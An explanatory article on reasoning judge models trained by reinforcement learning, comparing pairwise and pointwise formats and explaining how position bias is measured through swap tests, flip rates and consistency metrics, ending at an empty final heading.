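# Pairwise and pointwise reasoning judges: position bias under reinforcement learning

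## What are pairwise and pointwise judges, and how does reinforcement learning train them?

A judge model is a language model that evaluates what other language models write. It takes a prompt and one or more responses, and returns a preference or a score. Human raters did this work first, and researchers still check judge models against them, but human raters are slow and expensive, and a model under development can produce far more text than they could read.

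A *reasoning judge* writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict or a score. In 2025, several research groups began training such judges by reinforcement learning, in which the model makes many attempts at a task, a rule assigns rewards to the good ones, and training makes attempts like the rewarded ones more likely. Reasoning judges come in two formats. A *pairwise judge* reads two responses to the same prompt together and says which is better. A *pointwise judge* reads one response and scores it, and a program then compares the scores. A pairwise verdict can depend on which response the judge reads first, which researchers call *position bias*. A pointwise judge avoids this problem because it reads each response separately, but it can give both the same score, which leaves a tie.

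The best-known use of judges is ranking models. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023), Zheng, Chiang and colleagues had GPT-4 compare chatbots' answers to open-ended questions. Its preferences matched those of human voters more than 80% of the time, about as often as the humans matched each other. Judges also filter data, as when a developer samples a dozen responses to a prompt and keeps only the one the judge prefers. A third use is supplying rewards. In *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025), a judge model grades each response against a checklist specific to that prompt, and the grade becomes the reward for training another model. A judge's errors probably do the most damage in this third use, because training pushes the other model toward whatever the judge scores highly.

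### One prompt in both formats

*J1* (Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Meta about the J1 family of reasoning judges, includes one judge's reasoning about two responses to a math prompt. The prompt asks for the sum of the sums of all two-element subsets of {1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6}. One response lists the 15 subsets, adds up their sums and gets the correct answer, 105. The other is just as detailed but makes a mistake in the last addition and gets the wrong total.

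The pairwise instructions ask the judge to state its criteria, compare the two responses in detail, write a reference answer where that helps, and finish with the letter A or B. The judge first solved the problem. Each number appears in five subsets and the numbers from 1 to 6 add up to 21, so the total is 5 × 21 = 105. It then checked response A against that total, found the addition error in response B, and chose A.

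In the pointwise format, the same comparison takes two separate calls. Each call shows the judge the prompt and a single response, and asks it to describe an ideal answer and give a score from 0 to 10 with at most one decimal place. The response with the higher score wins. Pointwise judges also reason more briefly. During training, J1's pairwise judges mostly settled at around 500 tokens (word fragments) of reasoning, and its pointwise judge at 300 to 400. Whitehouse and colleagues attribute the difference to the pointwise judge not having to compare responses.

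Whether a judge is pairwise or pointwise depends on what it reads, regardless of its output format. In *JudgeLRM*, Chen, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained a judge that reads two responses in one prompt and gives each a score from 1 to 10. This judge is pairwise, even though it scores each response separately, and the order of the responses can affect its scores.

Zheng and colleagues described both formats and their drawbacks in 2023. The number of pairs grows with the square of the number of systems, so ranking 20 chatbots on one question takes 190 comparisons if every pair is compared once, but only 20 separate scores. Single scores may miss a subtle difference between two good answers, and they are likely to shift more than pairwise verdicts when the judge model changes. An older kind of evaluator, the scalar reward model, also scores one response at a time, but it outputs only a number,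 with no written reasoning. *JudgeBench* (2024), a collection of hard response pairs for testing judges, treats such a model like a pointwise judge, having it score each response independently and counting the higher-scoring response as the winner.

### Judges before 2025

The first judges were ordinary chat models with a good prompt, and they were weak at grading maths. Zheng and colleagues asked GPT-4 to grade answers to ten maths questions, showing it each pair of answers in both orders, and it accepted a wrong answer as correct in 14 of 20 trials. GPT-4 could solve at least some of these problems when asked separately, but the answers in the prompt misled it. Failures fell to 6 of 20 when the prompt told it to reason through the problem first, and to 3 of 20 when the prompt included a reference solution. Twenty trials are few, but the drop is large, and it is the basic argument for having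 a judge reason before it gives a verdict.

Developers then trained models specifically to judge. Two early ones, PandaLM and JudgeLM, learned by supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate finished judgments from people or GPT-4. Other groups used direct preference optimisation, which takes two examples of reasoning about a judgment, one better than the other, and trains the model toward the better one.

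There may be a limit to how much a judge can improve by imitating example verdicts. Chen and colleagues sorted PandaLM's test questions into five subject areas and found that supervised fine-tuning helped less in areas where more of the questions required reasoning. The linear fit has only five points and an R² of 0.53, so it is weak evidence for a general rule. But it is consistent with the concern that a judge trained on finished verdicts learns their style more readily than the reasoning behind them.

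### Judging as a task with a checkable answer

Reinforcement learning needs a reward. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (Pan, Liang and Lin, 2026) distinguishes three common sources: feedback from people, which is expensive; feedback from AI models, which is cheap but carries those models' biases; and *verifiable* rewards, where a program checks the output against a known answer. Verifiable rewards have driven much of the recent progress in mathematics and coding, but they only work where there is an answer to check, and there doesn't seem to be one when the question is which of two travel essays is better.

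A comparison has a checkable answer if the trainer builds the pair knowing which response is worse. The judge reads the pair, reasons, and names a winner, and the program gives a *correctness reward* when the verdict matches the label. Nobody has to grade the reasoning. Xu, Zhou and colleagues (2025) point out in *J4R* that judging suits this kind of training well because it has few possible outcomes, such as A or B for a comparison or perhaps 1 to 5 for a rating.

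Whitehouse and colleagues, for example, trained J1 on 22,000 synthetic pairs, with no human annotation. Of these, 17,000 start from prompts in WildChat, a collection of real conversations between users and ChatGPT. Given each prompt and a baseline response, a language model writes a new prompt that is "highly relevant but not semantically identical" to the original. It then writes a good answer to the new prompt, and that answer is used as the worse response to the original prompt.

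One of these prompts is a logic puzzle about three objects in a row. The task is to decide whether the bag can be to the left of the table and to the right of the box if the box is to the right of the table. The better response correctly answers that this is impossible. In the distorted version, the bag is still to the left of the table, but the box is between them. This arrangement is possible (bag, box, table), so the response to the distorted version correctly answers "possible". That response is fluent and well organised, but it is the wrong answer to the original puzzle.

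The other 5,000 pairs come from MATH, a set of competition problems with known solutions. In these pairs, the worse response is a model-generated solution that doesn't reach the correct final answer.

The two sources of labels are not equally reliable. A response with a wrong final answer is certain to be wrong, but a response to a distorted prompt is only intended to be worse, and if the distortion is slight, it may still serve the original user well enough. A judge could also do quite well on these pairs just by checking whether each response addresses the prompt, and still be poor at ranking two responses that both do. However, distorted prompts make it easy to produce many labels, including for open-ended requests that no answer key could cover.

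The same pairs can also train a pointwise judge if it scores the two responses separately and receives a reward when the better one gets the higher score.

### How GRPO turns rewards into learning

Most of the reasoning judges of 2025 learn through Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for training language models in mathematics. The usual method before it, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), trains a second model of about the same size to predict the first model's reward, as a baseline for telling good results from ordinary ones. GRPO replaces that prediction with the average reward from several attempts by the first model at the same problem.

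For a pairwise judge, one round goes like this:

1. The program takes one prompt with its two responses and samples a group of *rollouts* from the judge. A rollout is one complete piece of reasoning with its verdict. J1 used 5 per prompt; *DeepSeekMath* used 64 for its maths problems.
2. It gives each rollout a reward, for instance 1 if the verdict names the better response and 0 if not.
3. It computes each rollout's *advantage*, the amount by which its reward exceeds the group average, divided by the group's standard deviation.
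4. It adjusts the judge so that the tokens in rollouts with a positive advantage become more likely and those in rollouts with a negative advantage less likely. A clipping rule limits the size of each adjustment, and usually a penalty discourages the judge from drifting far from the model it started as.

If the rewards in a group have mean μ and standard deviation s, a rollout with reward R has the advantage

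$$\frac{R - \mu}{s + \delta}$$

where δ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Say four of five rollouts name the better response. The mean is 0.8 and the standard deviation is 0.4, so each correct rollout has an advantage of (1 − 0.8)/0.4 = 0.5 and the wrong one has (0 − 0.8)/0.4 = −2. The single mistake gets a push four times as strong as any single success. With five rollouts these are the possible cases:

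| Correct rollouts | Mean | Standard deviation | Advantage if correct | Advantage if wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 of 5 | 1.0 | 0 | 0 | – |
| 4 of 5 | 0.8 | 0.40 | +0.50 | −2.00 |
| 3 of 5 | 0.6 | 0.49 | +0.82 | −1.22 |
| 2 of 5 | 0.4 | 0.49 | +1.22 | −0.82 |
| 1 of 5 | 0.2 | 0.40 | +2.00 | −0.50 |
| 0 of 5 | 0 | 0 | – | 0 |

In the top and bottom rows, the rollouts are all right or all wrong, so they earn the same reward, every advantage is zero, and the judge learns nothing from the pair. It learns only from pairs on which its rollouts differ in correctness. If it has a 90% chance of getting a pair right on each try, five tries will all be right 59% of the time, so it learns nothing from more than half of its encounters with that pair. On a pair where it is guessing, five tries agree only about 6% of the time. *OR Else* (2026), a paper on a different way of limiting the updates, likewise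 notes that the quality of the advantage estimate depends on the size of the group and the diversity of its rewards.

Dividing by the standard deviation has the side effect of magnifying advantages in groups where nearly all rollouts receive the same reward, as the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains. A 2025 proposal removes the division, which would reduce the advantage of a lone correct rollout in a group of five from 2 to 0.8. The textbook describes this as a drawback, since a rare success on a hard problem may be what the model should learn from.

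Another limitation affects judges more than models that solve maths problems. Every token in a rollout gets the same advantage, so sound and unsound steps within one piece of reasoning earn the same reward. *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning* (2026) makes this point about methods that add up a judge's checklist scores into one reward for the whole response. A model that guesses at a competition problem will almost never get the right number. Judging has few possible outcomes, which makes it easy to check but also means that a pairwise judge that guesses is right half the time. The reward then reinforces whatever reasoning came before the lucky guess.

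### The judges of 2025

JudgeLRM was among the first judges trained this way. Its two models, with 3 and 7 billion parameters, were trained by reinforcement learning alone on comparisons labelled by GPT-4, so a judgment counts as correct when it agrees with GPT-4. A well-formatted output earns 1 point. Putting the two responses in the right order earns 2 more, and the wrong order loses 1.5. When the order is right, scores close to the reference earn up to 1 more, and a gap at least as wide as the reference gap earns 0.2. If the reference scores are 8 and 5, a well-formatted answer of 9 and 5 receives 3.8 points, and one of 5 and 8 receives −0.5. When Chen and colleagues removed the two smaller bonuses for the scores, the 7-billion-parameter model's F1 (a combined measure of precision and recall) on PandaLM's human-labelled test fell from 75.1 to 70.4.

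*RM-R1* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) first trains a judge to imitate reasoning written by stronger models such as o3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then applies GRPO. The judge classifies each prompt as a reasoning task or a chat task. For a reasoning task, it solves the problem itself before comparing the responses, and for a chat task, it writes its own weighted criteria. The reward is simply +1 for the right verdict and −1 for the wrong one. Whitehouse and colleagues report that DeepSeek-GRM, a 27-billion-parameter judge from the same year, used 1.27 million examples for fine-tuning and then 237,000 for reinforcement learning, compared with 22,000 pairs for J1.

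J1 comes in sizes of 8, 32 and 70 billion parameters, in both pairwise and pointwise formats. Its basic reward is 1 for a correct verdict and 0 otherwise, which under GRPO is equivalent to RM-R1's scale of +1 and −1. With four right and one wrong, rewards of +1 and −1 have a mean of 0.6 and a standard deviation of 0.8, which gives advantages of 0.5 and −2, the same as with rewards of 1 and 0. Whitehouse and colleagues report that a penalty for wrong verdicts made their 8-billion-parameter judge slightly worse, with an average of 60.4 over five benchmarks against 61.8 without it. If they used the GRPO formula as published, the two runs had the same incentives, and the gap probably reflects ordinary variation between training runs or some detail such as how the code treats an unreadable verdict. Differences of a point or so between other versions of these judges call for the same caution.

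Later work has extended this approach. *Incentivizing Agentic Reasoning in LLM Judges via Tool-Integrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a judge that can write and run code while reasoning, which helps when the question depends on an exact calculation. *Think-J* (Huang, He and colleagues, 2026) starts from a small set of curated examples and compares training with a rule-based reward to training on examples that a separate critic model selects.

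The training of J4R, a judge with 7 billion parameters, departs furthest from standard GRPO. Xu and colleagues put rollouts from both orders of a pair in the same group, and they base part of each rollout's advantage on a comparison across both orders, so that the judge learns to treat them as the same problem.

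## What is position bias, and how is it measured?

Zheng and colleagues gave GPT-4 two answers to the same open-ended question, one from GPT-3.5 and one from a smaller chatbot, Vicuna-13B. With GPT-3.5's answer first, GPT-4 called that answer more detailed and preferred it. When they swapped the order, GPT-4 preferred Vicuna's. The answers hadn't changed, so something other than their content decided at least one of the verdicts. Zheng and colleagues suspected the training data or the way these models process text from left to right, but left the question open.

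### The swap test

To test for position bias, researchers have the judge compare each pair twice, swapping the responses the second time. They then translate each verdict from a position into a response. A judge that picks the first response in one order and the second in the other has chosen the same response both times. If the tester knows which response is better and the judge has to choose one, each pair has one of three outcomes:

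- The judge picks the better response in both orders. The share of such pairs is the *consistent accuracy*, C.
- The judge picks the worse response in both orders. The share of these pairs is the *both-wrong rate*, W.
- The judge picks a different response after the swap, so it is right in one order and wrong in the other. This is a *flip*, and the share of flips is F.

The three shares add up to 1. *Average accuracy*, A, counts single verdicts instead of pairs. A pair in C supplies two correct verdicts out of two, a flip supplies one, and a pair in W supplies none, so

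$$A = C + \frac{F}{2}$$

*Consistency* is the share of pairs on which the judge picks the same response in both orders, which is C + W, or 1 − F. It is easy to measure because testers don't need to know which response is better, but for the same reason it counts a pair in W as a success.

A judge's *discrimination* is how much more often it picks the better response than the worse one. Flips contribute one verdict to each side and cancel out, which leaves C − W. Replacing W with 1 − C − F gives

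$$C - W = 2C + F - 1 = 2A - 1$$

Discrimination therefore depends only on average accuracy, A. The share of pairs judged correctly in both orders is C = A − F/2, and the share judged wrongly in both is W = 1 − A − F/2, where F is the share that flip. If flips disappear while A stays the same, half of the flipped pairs become correct in both orders and half become wrong in both.

A judge with an average accuracy of 60% that flips on 40% of pairs is right in both orders on 40% of pairs (C) and wrong in both orders on 20% (W). If training removes every flip and leaves average accuracy at 60%, C rises to 60% and W to 40%. Consistency rises from 60% to 100%, which, together with the 20-point gain in consistent accuracy (C), would look like a large improvement on a leaderboard. Discrimination (C − W) stays at 20 points.

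Cohen's κ is a similar measure that corrects the agreement between two raters for the agreement they would reach by chance. When the better response appears in each position equally often, chance agreement is ½, so κ between the judge and the labels is (A − ½)/½, which is again 2A − 1.

### Three judges that are right half the time

Three hypothetical judges each compare the same 100 pairs of responses without regard to quality. The longer response is better in exactly 50 of the pairs. One judge always picks the first response, another tosses a coin for each verdict, and the third always picks the longer response.

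The judge that picks the first response flips on all 100 pairs, because the swap always puts the other response first. The judge that tosses a coin has four equally likely results on each pair: right both times, wrong both times, right then wrong, and wrong then right. The judge that picks the longer response never flips, because swapping the responses doesn't change their lengths.

| Judge | C | W | F | Consistency | Average accuracy | Discrimination |
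|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always picks the first response | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0% | 50% | 0 |
| Tosses a coin | 25% | 25% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 0 |
| Always picks the longer response | 50% | 50% | 0% | 100% | 50% | 0 |

None of these judges can tell a good response from a bad one, as average accuracy and discrimination both show. Yet their consistency ranges from 0% to 100% and their consistent accuracy from 0% to 50%, and the judge that measures length scores well above the coin on both. (The coin's figures are averages over many repetitions.)

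### What to do with a flip

In 2023, the common practice was to call a flip a tie. Zheng and colleagues declared a winner only if GPT-4 preferred the same answer in both orders. If a tie is worth half a win, the better response scores C + F/2, which is A again. The rule stops position from favouring either chatbot in a ranking, but it doesn't make the judge better at telling answers apart. They also mentioned assigning positions at random, which needs only one judgment per pair instead of two and lets the errors balance out over many comparisons.

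"Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena" tested position bias on pairs of similar answers. GPT-3.5 wrote two answers to each of the 80 questions in MT-Bench, a set of open-ended chat questions. The test was hard because even people sometimes couldn't tell the two answers apart. GPT-4 gave the same verdict in both orders on 65.0% of pairs, GPT-3.5 on 46.2% and Claude-v1 on 23.8%. Claude-v1 favoured the first answer on 75% of pairs, partly because of the label "Assistant A". Renaming the assistants raised its consistency to 56.2% and made it lean toward the second answer instead.

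Adding three examples of good judgments to the prompt raised GPT-4's consistency from 65.0% to 77.5%. Zheng and colleagues still chose not to use the examples by default, partly because of the cost and partly because "high consistency may not imply high accuracy". Their pairs had no known better answer, so the test could not show whether the examples also made GPT-4 more accurate.

Benchmarks with known answers differ in how they treat flips. RewardBench, a collection of about 3,000 pairs with one preferred response each, scores each pair in only one order. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) point out in *Reliability without Validity* that its standard loader for judges that write text puts the preferred response first in every pair, so a judge that always picked the first response would score 100%. They therefore randomised the positions, as the benchmark's official script does. A random single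 order gives a fair estimate of A with half as many judgments as a swap test, but it can't separate C, W and F.

*JudgeBench* tests each pair of responses in both orders and counts a flipped verdict as an error. For judges that can declare a tie, one correct verdict and one tie count as correct, while two ties count as wrong. In *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, Singh, Xu and colleagues (2025) use the strict version of consistent accuracy, which requires a correct verdict in both orders. They call testing both orders standard practice for judges.

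A judge that guesses separately in each order is right in both 25% of the time, but *JudgeBench* treats 50% as the random baseline when discussing its results. It places nearly all the fine-tuned judges well below that baseline, though JudgeLM-7B, at 25.1%, did about as well as guessing, and Prometheus2-7b, at 34.9%, did somewhat better. It also puts GPT-4o with a plain prompt, at 50.9%, at the level of random guessing. Without ties, a consistent accuracy of 50.9% allows an average accuracy anywhere from 50.9%, if the judge got all the remaining pairs wrong in both orders, to 75.4%, if it got each of them right in only one order.

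When a paper publishes both average accuracy (A) and consistent accuracy (C), readers can calculate the share of pairs on which the judge flips, F = 2(A − C), and the share it gets wrong in both orders, W = 1 + C − 2A. *Tampered ML* (Ebadian, Alamdari and colleagues, 2026) reports both for a test in which the judge reads two proposals for a machine learning experiment, one from a published paper and the other a copy edited to contain a single methodological flaw. Claude Opus 4.6 had an average accuracy of about 66% and a consistent accuracy of 43%. It therefore flipped on about 46% of pairs and was wrong in both orders on about 11%, so most of its errors depended on the order.

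### Telling position bias from noise

Any randomness in a judge's verdicts produces some flips, even if the judge has no position bias. A judge that decides by coin toss, for example, flips on half of the pairs. If a judge picks the better response with probability p in either order, and the two runs are independent, it flips with probability 2p(1 − p). At p = 0.9 that is 18%. Randomness alone can't push the flip rate above 50% when there are two possible verdicts, or above two thirds when ties are allowed.

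Shi, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Judging the Judges*, separate noise from position bias with three measures:

- *Repetition stability* is how reliably a judge repeats itself when nothing changes. The tester puts the same pair to the judge several times in the same order and takes the share of the most common verdict, averaged over pairs.
- *Position consistency* is the share of pairs on which the judge prefers the same response after the swap, the same quantity as consistency above.
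- *Preference fairness* gives the direction of the bias, from −1 for a judge that always picks the first response to +1 for one that always picks the second. The published formula multiplies the number of flips in each direction by its share of all flips and subtracts one product from the other. This simplifies to the difference between the two numbers, which Shi and colleagues then rescale.

They applied these measures to 15 judges on MT-Bench and on DevBench, a benchmark of software development tasks. On MT-Bench, GPT-4 had a repetition stability of 0.97 and a position consistency of 0.82, so its verdicts changed far more often when the responses were swapped than when the same comparison was repeated. Its preference fairness was 0.02, meaning that its flips favored each position about equally. On DevBench, Claude 3 Haiku had a repetition stability of 0.90, a position consistency of 0.23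 and a preference fairness of 0.75, so its verdicts were stable when comparisons were repeated but mostly favored whichever response came second.

Later experiments also found that order affects verdicts more than chance does. *Will the Judge Flip?* (Shaik, Villuri and Doboli, 2026) tested four small judges with random sampling turned off. Repeating 100 pairs in the same order changed no verdicts, but swapping the responses changed between 19 and 47, depending on the judge. Hosted models are less repeatable. In *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026), two judges compared answers to 80 prompts ten times each in a fixed order. Claude Haiku 4.5 gave the same verdict all ten times on 92.5% of the prompts, and Gemini 2.5 Pro did so on 76% to 82%, depending on the order. In such models, a swap test therefore counts some variation between runs as position bias.

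Repeatability doesn't rule out position bias either, since a judge that always picked the first response would be perfectly repeatable. Of the judges that Norman and colleagues ran repeatedly, Qwen 3 8B was the most repeatable on MT-Bench, scoring 0.992 out of 1, but it also had the highest flip rate there, 18.9%.

The direction of the bias varies with the judge and the task. Judges from 2023 mostly favoured the first response. *BayesJudge* (2026) tested judges on summaries of news articles. Claude Haiku 4.5 showed an order effect on 908 samples, picking the second response both times on 794 of them and the first response both times on one. DeepSeek-V4-Flash showed an effect on only 142 samples, of which 68 leaned toward the second response and 38 toward the first.

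Researchers often report the direction of position bias as the distance between 50% and the share of verdicts that go to the first position. This distance can be close to zero even when a judge flips often, because flips in opposite directions cancel. Without ties, it cannot exceed half the flip rate. Norman and colleagues report a distance of 0.192 for Qwen 3 8B on MT-Bench, slightly above the model's entire flip rate, so ties or some other difference in counting probably affect these numbers, and the flip rates are easier to interpret.

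### How large the bias is now

The largest recent survey is by Norman and colleagues, who made about 541,000 judgments in March and April 2026. Across the 16 judges in their swap test, the median flip rate was 0.09 on MT-Bench and 0.17 on JudgeBench, whose pairs each contain one objectively correct and one incorrect response. (Their detailed table lists 17 judges, which gives nearly the same medians.) Ten of those 17 flipped at least one and a half times as often on JudgeBench as on MT-Bench. This selection shows the range:

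| Judge | Flip rate on MT-Bench | Flip rate on JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3.5% | 2.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 3.8% | 2.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4.1% | 8.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 11.4% | 10.5% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 7.7% | 25.3% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 18.9% | 36.7% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 12.7% | 38.0% |

The two steadiest judges flipped less on JudgeBench than on MT-Bench, although JudgeBench was harder for most of the others. A likely reason is that JudgeBench is no longer hard for these two, since both matched its labels about 96% of the time. On MT-Bench, where the labels are human preferences, some pairs have no clear winner even for a very capable judge, so small influences such as order can change the verdict.

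These are general-purpose models, and Norman and colleagues switched off or limited built-in reasoning where they could, so the results may not carry over to judges that reason at length. The frontier models in *Tampered ML* did reason, and some of them flipped far more. Claude Opus 4.6 had a flip rate of 2.2% on JudgeBench but about 46% in *Tampered ML*. The strongest models in that test, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 5, had an average accuracy of 86% to 88% and a consistent accuracy of 78% to 79%, so they flipped on roughly one pair in six.

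Differences in the test material explain much of the gap. The median proposal in *Tampered ML* runs to about 1,050 words, and the flaw changes only 2% of the text. Ebadian and colleagues also removed pairs that a group of models had already solved in both orders, so the remaining set has more flips and errors than an unfiltered one would. Even so, a low flip rate on one benchmark is evidently a poor predictor of how a judge will behave on another.

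Several of these models, most clearly the Opus models, reasoned for longer and reported less confidence when the flawed proposal came first, even on pairs they judged correctly in both orders.

Other recent measurements are mostly higher than those of Norman and colleagues. In *LLMAdBench* (2026), eight judges compared responses that contained advertising, and on average 31.4% of their verdicts changed when the responses swapped positions. The rate for the best judge was 24.4%. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) reports 25.3% for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, 44.4% for a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model and 76.2% for Llama 3 8B. The last figure is too high for random guessing to explain, even with ties. Researchers use several names for these rates, including position flip rate, inconsistency rate, swap error and, in *A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge* (2024), conflict rate. Some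 versions also count a change to or from a tie, so the numbers aren't strictly comparable.

The small judges that Shaik and colleagues tested flipped on 32% to 50% of JudgeBench pairs. When they did not flip, they were right only 60% to 69% of the time, depending on the judge, so discarding every flip would still leave many wrong verdicts. Shaik and colleagues also trained a simple classifier on the judge's internal activations just before its first verdict, to predict flips without running the judge on the second order. Given one pair that flips and one that doesn't, the classifier rated the flipping pair as more likely to flip 62% to 85% of the time. That might be accurate enough to choose which pairs to check in both orders, but not to replace the swap test.

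### Why accurate judges flip less

Judges seem to flip more often when two responses are close in quality. Shi and colleagues found that judges became more consistent as the quality gap grew, but they estimated the gap from the judges' own win rates, counting each flip as a tie. A judge that flips on most pairs will therefore have a win rate near 50%, and so a small estimated gap, whatever the true difference in quality. At least part of the relationship between consistency and the quality gap therefore comes from how the gap was defined.

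A similar problem arises when comparing judges. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) tested eight judges on LLMBar, an adversarial set of 419 pairs. The relationship between accuracy and flip rate was nearly linear, with a correlation of −0.957. The smallest judge, Qwen3-1.7B, flipped on 32.0% of pairs, while the four MiniMax models flipped on 11.7% to 14.7%.

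Yang and colleagues describe the link between flipping less and accuracy as an association rather than a mechanism, and they don't claim that training a judge to flip less will make it more accurate. Their eight judges come from only two model families, four sizes of Qwen3 and four releases of MiniMax, so they are not eight independent observations. More capable models are also likely to do better on both measures, so training a judge to be consistent may do nothing for its accuracy.

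Average accuracy also limits how often a judge can flip. Every flip includes a wrong verdict, so F can't exceed 2(1 − A). A very accurate judge must therefore be fairly consistent; one with 90% average accuracy can flip on at most 20% of pairs. But a judge that never flips can have any accuracy from 0% to 100%.

Qwen3-1.7B's accuracy on LLMBar was 46.3%. If that is also its average over the two orders, it was right in both orders on about 30% of pairs (C) and wrong in both on about 38% (W), so its consistent verdicts were wrong more often than right. Removing all of its flips without changing its average accuracy (A) would raise W to 54%.

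The relationship between flip rate and accuracy isn't reliable among stronger judges either. On JudgeBench, Norman and colleagues found that GPT-5.4 flipped less often than MiniMax M2.7 (10.5% against 15.6%) but also matched the labels less often (81.2% against 86.8%).

There is still some reason to think that consistency training could help. Ebadian and colleagues took pairs that a model had judged correctly in only one order and had another model check whether the judge's reasoning in that order had caught the planted flaw. Claude Opus 4.6 had caught it in 92% of cases. The correct verdicts were mostly not lucky guesses, so training might teach a judge to keep the sound argument in both orders. But in the other order the judge argued for the flawed proposal, sometimes defending the same choice it had criticised, and a reward for consistency alone is the same whichever argument the judge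 keeps. Finding out which argument it keeps requires measuring A, or C and W together, on the same judge before and after training.

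## Does rewarding correct verdicts alone remove position bias?

The simplest way to train a reasoning judge is to reward correct verdicts and ignore whether they stay the same when the two responses are swapped. This usually makes judges change their verdicts less often after a swap, but on difficult pairs they still do so between a quarter and nearly half of the time.

### What the reward does to a positional habit

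If the better response comes first in half of the training pairs, a judge that always picks the first response is right half the time. Any judge that can tell good responses from bad ones earns more reward. When swapping the order of the responses flips the judge's choice, one of the two verdicts is wrong, so training that keeps raising average accuracy must eventually reduce flips.

This argument depends on balanced data. If the better response came first in 70% of pairs, a judge that always picked the first response would earn 70% of the reward. Picking the first response would also be its best strategy on any pair it couldn't otherwise decide. Shuffling the order of the responses within each pair removes this incentive.

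Shuffling the responses doesn't penalise a habit of picking the first one when the judge can't tell which is better, because the habit is right half the time on average, the same as guessing. Suppose a judge picks the first response in four of five rollouts, whatever the responses contain. When the better response is first, GRPO gives each of those four rollouts an advantage of +0.5 and the fifth −2. When the better response is second, the four get −0.5 each and the fifth gets +2. The two updates change the habit by equal amounts in opposite directions, so they cancel. A judge that always picks the first response gets no update, because its five rollouts all receive the same reward.

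Standard GRPO treats the two orders of a pair as unrelated problems, and its reward does not penalise disagreement between the two verdicts. Zheng, Yuan and colleagues (2026) call this weakness permutation-blindness in *Mitigating Selection Bias in Large Language Models via Permutation-Aware GRPO*.

On most pairs, a judge probably has some sense of quality as well as some lean toward a position. In a simple model, *d* is the strength of its preference for the better response and *b* is its lean toward the first position. With σ as the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability, average accuracy is

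$$A = \frac{\sigma(d+b) + \sigma(d-b)}{2}$$

| Preference for the better response (*d*) | Accuracy with a lean of *b* = 2 | Accuracy with no lean |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (mostly right) | 61% | 73% |
| 0 (no idea) | 50% | 50% |
| −1 (mostly wrong) | 39% | 27% |

A correctness reward should reduce position bias on pairs where the judge leans toward the better response, and have no effect where the judge has no preference. Where the judge leans toward the worse response, position bias increases the expected reward, because choosing by position is right half the time and the judge's own preference is right less often. Real judges use the same parameters for every pair, so what they learn on easy pairs may carry over to hard ones.

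### Flips before and after training

Whitehouse and colleagues trained one version of their 8-billion-parameter J1 judge on each pair in a single, randomly chosen order. They tested it on PPE Correctness, a set of response pairs with checkable answers in areas such as maths, science and coding. Swapping the order of the responses changed the untrained Llama model's verdict on 44.1% of pairs and the trained judge's on 36.7%.

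On JudgeBench, the untrained model was right 67.4% of the time in one order and 42.3% in the other. After training, those figures were 48.3% and 59.4%. The gap shrank from 25.1 points to 11.1 and changed direction, so training seems to have replaced a strong lean toward one position with a weaker lean toward the other. This fits the model above, in which nothing reduces the lean to exactly zero on pairs the judge can't decide.

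The largest reported improvement comes from Zheng, Yuan and colleagues, who trained Llama-3.1-8B with plain GRPO on human votes from Chatbot Arena. The reward was +1 or −1 for the verdict, with small adjustments for length and format. Consistency on MT-Bench rose from 25.2% to 80.6%. However, the untrained model scored 25.2% when it answered immediately and 68.2% when it reasoned first. If the trained judge also reasoned first, as seems likely, about three quarters of the improvement needed no training.

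In the J4R paper, Xu and colleagues applied plain GRPO to CompassJudger-7B, an existing judge. They trained it on about 10,000 pairs of responses to maths and reading-comprehension questions, with the better response first in half of the pairs. The table compares all three experiments, using the reasoning version of Llama as the starting point for the second. J1's average accuracies are means of its accuracies in the two response orders, and CompassJudger's are calculated from its consistency and consistent accuracy.

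| Judge and benchmark | Flips before | Flips after | Average accuracy before | Average accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| J1-8B, PPE Correctness | 44.1% | 36.7% | 54.4% | 58.0% |
| J1-8B, JudgeBench | 37.4% | 32.9% | 54.9% | 53.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, MT-Bench | 31.8% | 19.4% | 68.7% | 75.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, JudgeBench | 51.5% | 43.9% | 39.0% | 48.2% |
| CompassJudger-7B, JudgeBench | 31.1% | 26.6% | 64.7% | 65.3% |
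| CompassJudger-7B, ReasoningJudgeBench | 31.4% | 24.5% | 53.4% | 53.6% |

Flips fell by between 4.5 and 12.4 points in every row, but accuracy didn't always improve. On ReasoningJudgeBench, a set of 1,483 hard pairs that Xu and colleagues built, CompassJudger flipped much less after training but was hardly more accurate. The share of pairs it judged correctly in both orders rose from 37.7% to 41.3%, and the share it judged wrongly in both from 30.9% to 34.2%. So even a reward for correctness alone can make a judge more consistent on new problems without making it better at choosing. Perhaps the judge learned to rely on something else that doesn't depend on order, such as style, but the experiment can't show whether it did.

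Llama's accuracy of 39.0% on JudgeBench before training is well below chance, probably because some verdicts were unreadable and counted as wrong, so part of the later gain may just be better formatting. After training, the judge was right in both orders on 28.2% of pairs and wrong in both on about 27.9%, whereas random guessing would give 25% for each.

Imitation did worse than reinforcement learning on the same problems. When Xu and colleagues fine-tuned CompassJudger on a larger model's written judgments, with balanced labels, its consistency on ReasoningJudgeBench fell from 68.6% to 57.1%. Direct preference optimisation left it almost unchanged, at 69.7%, while GRPO raised it to 75.5%. Balanced labels alone therefore don't explain the improvement under GRPO.

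### Order effects that remain

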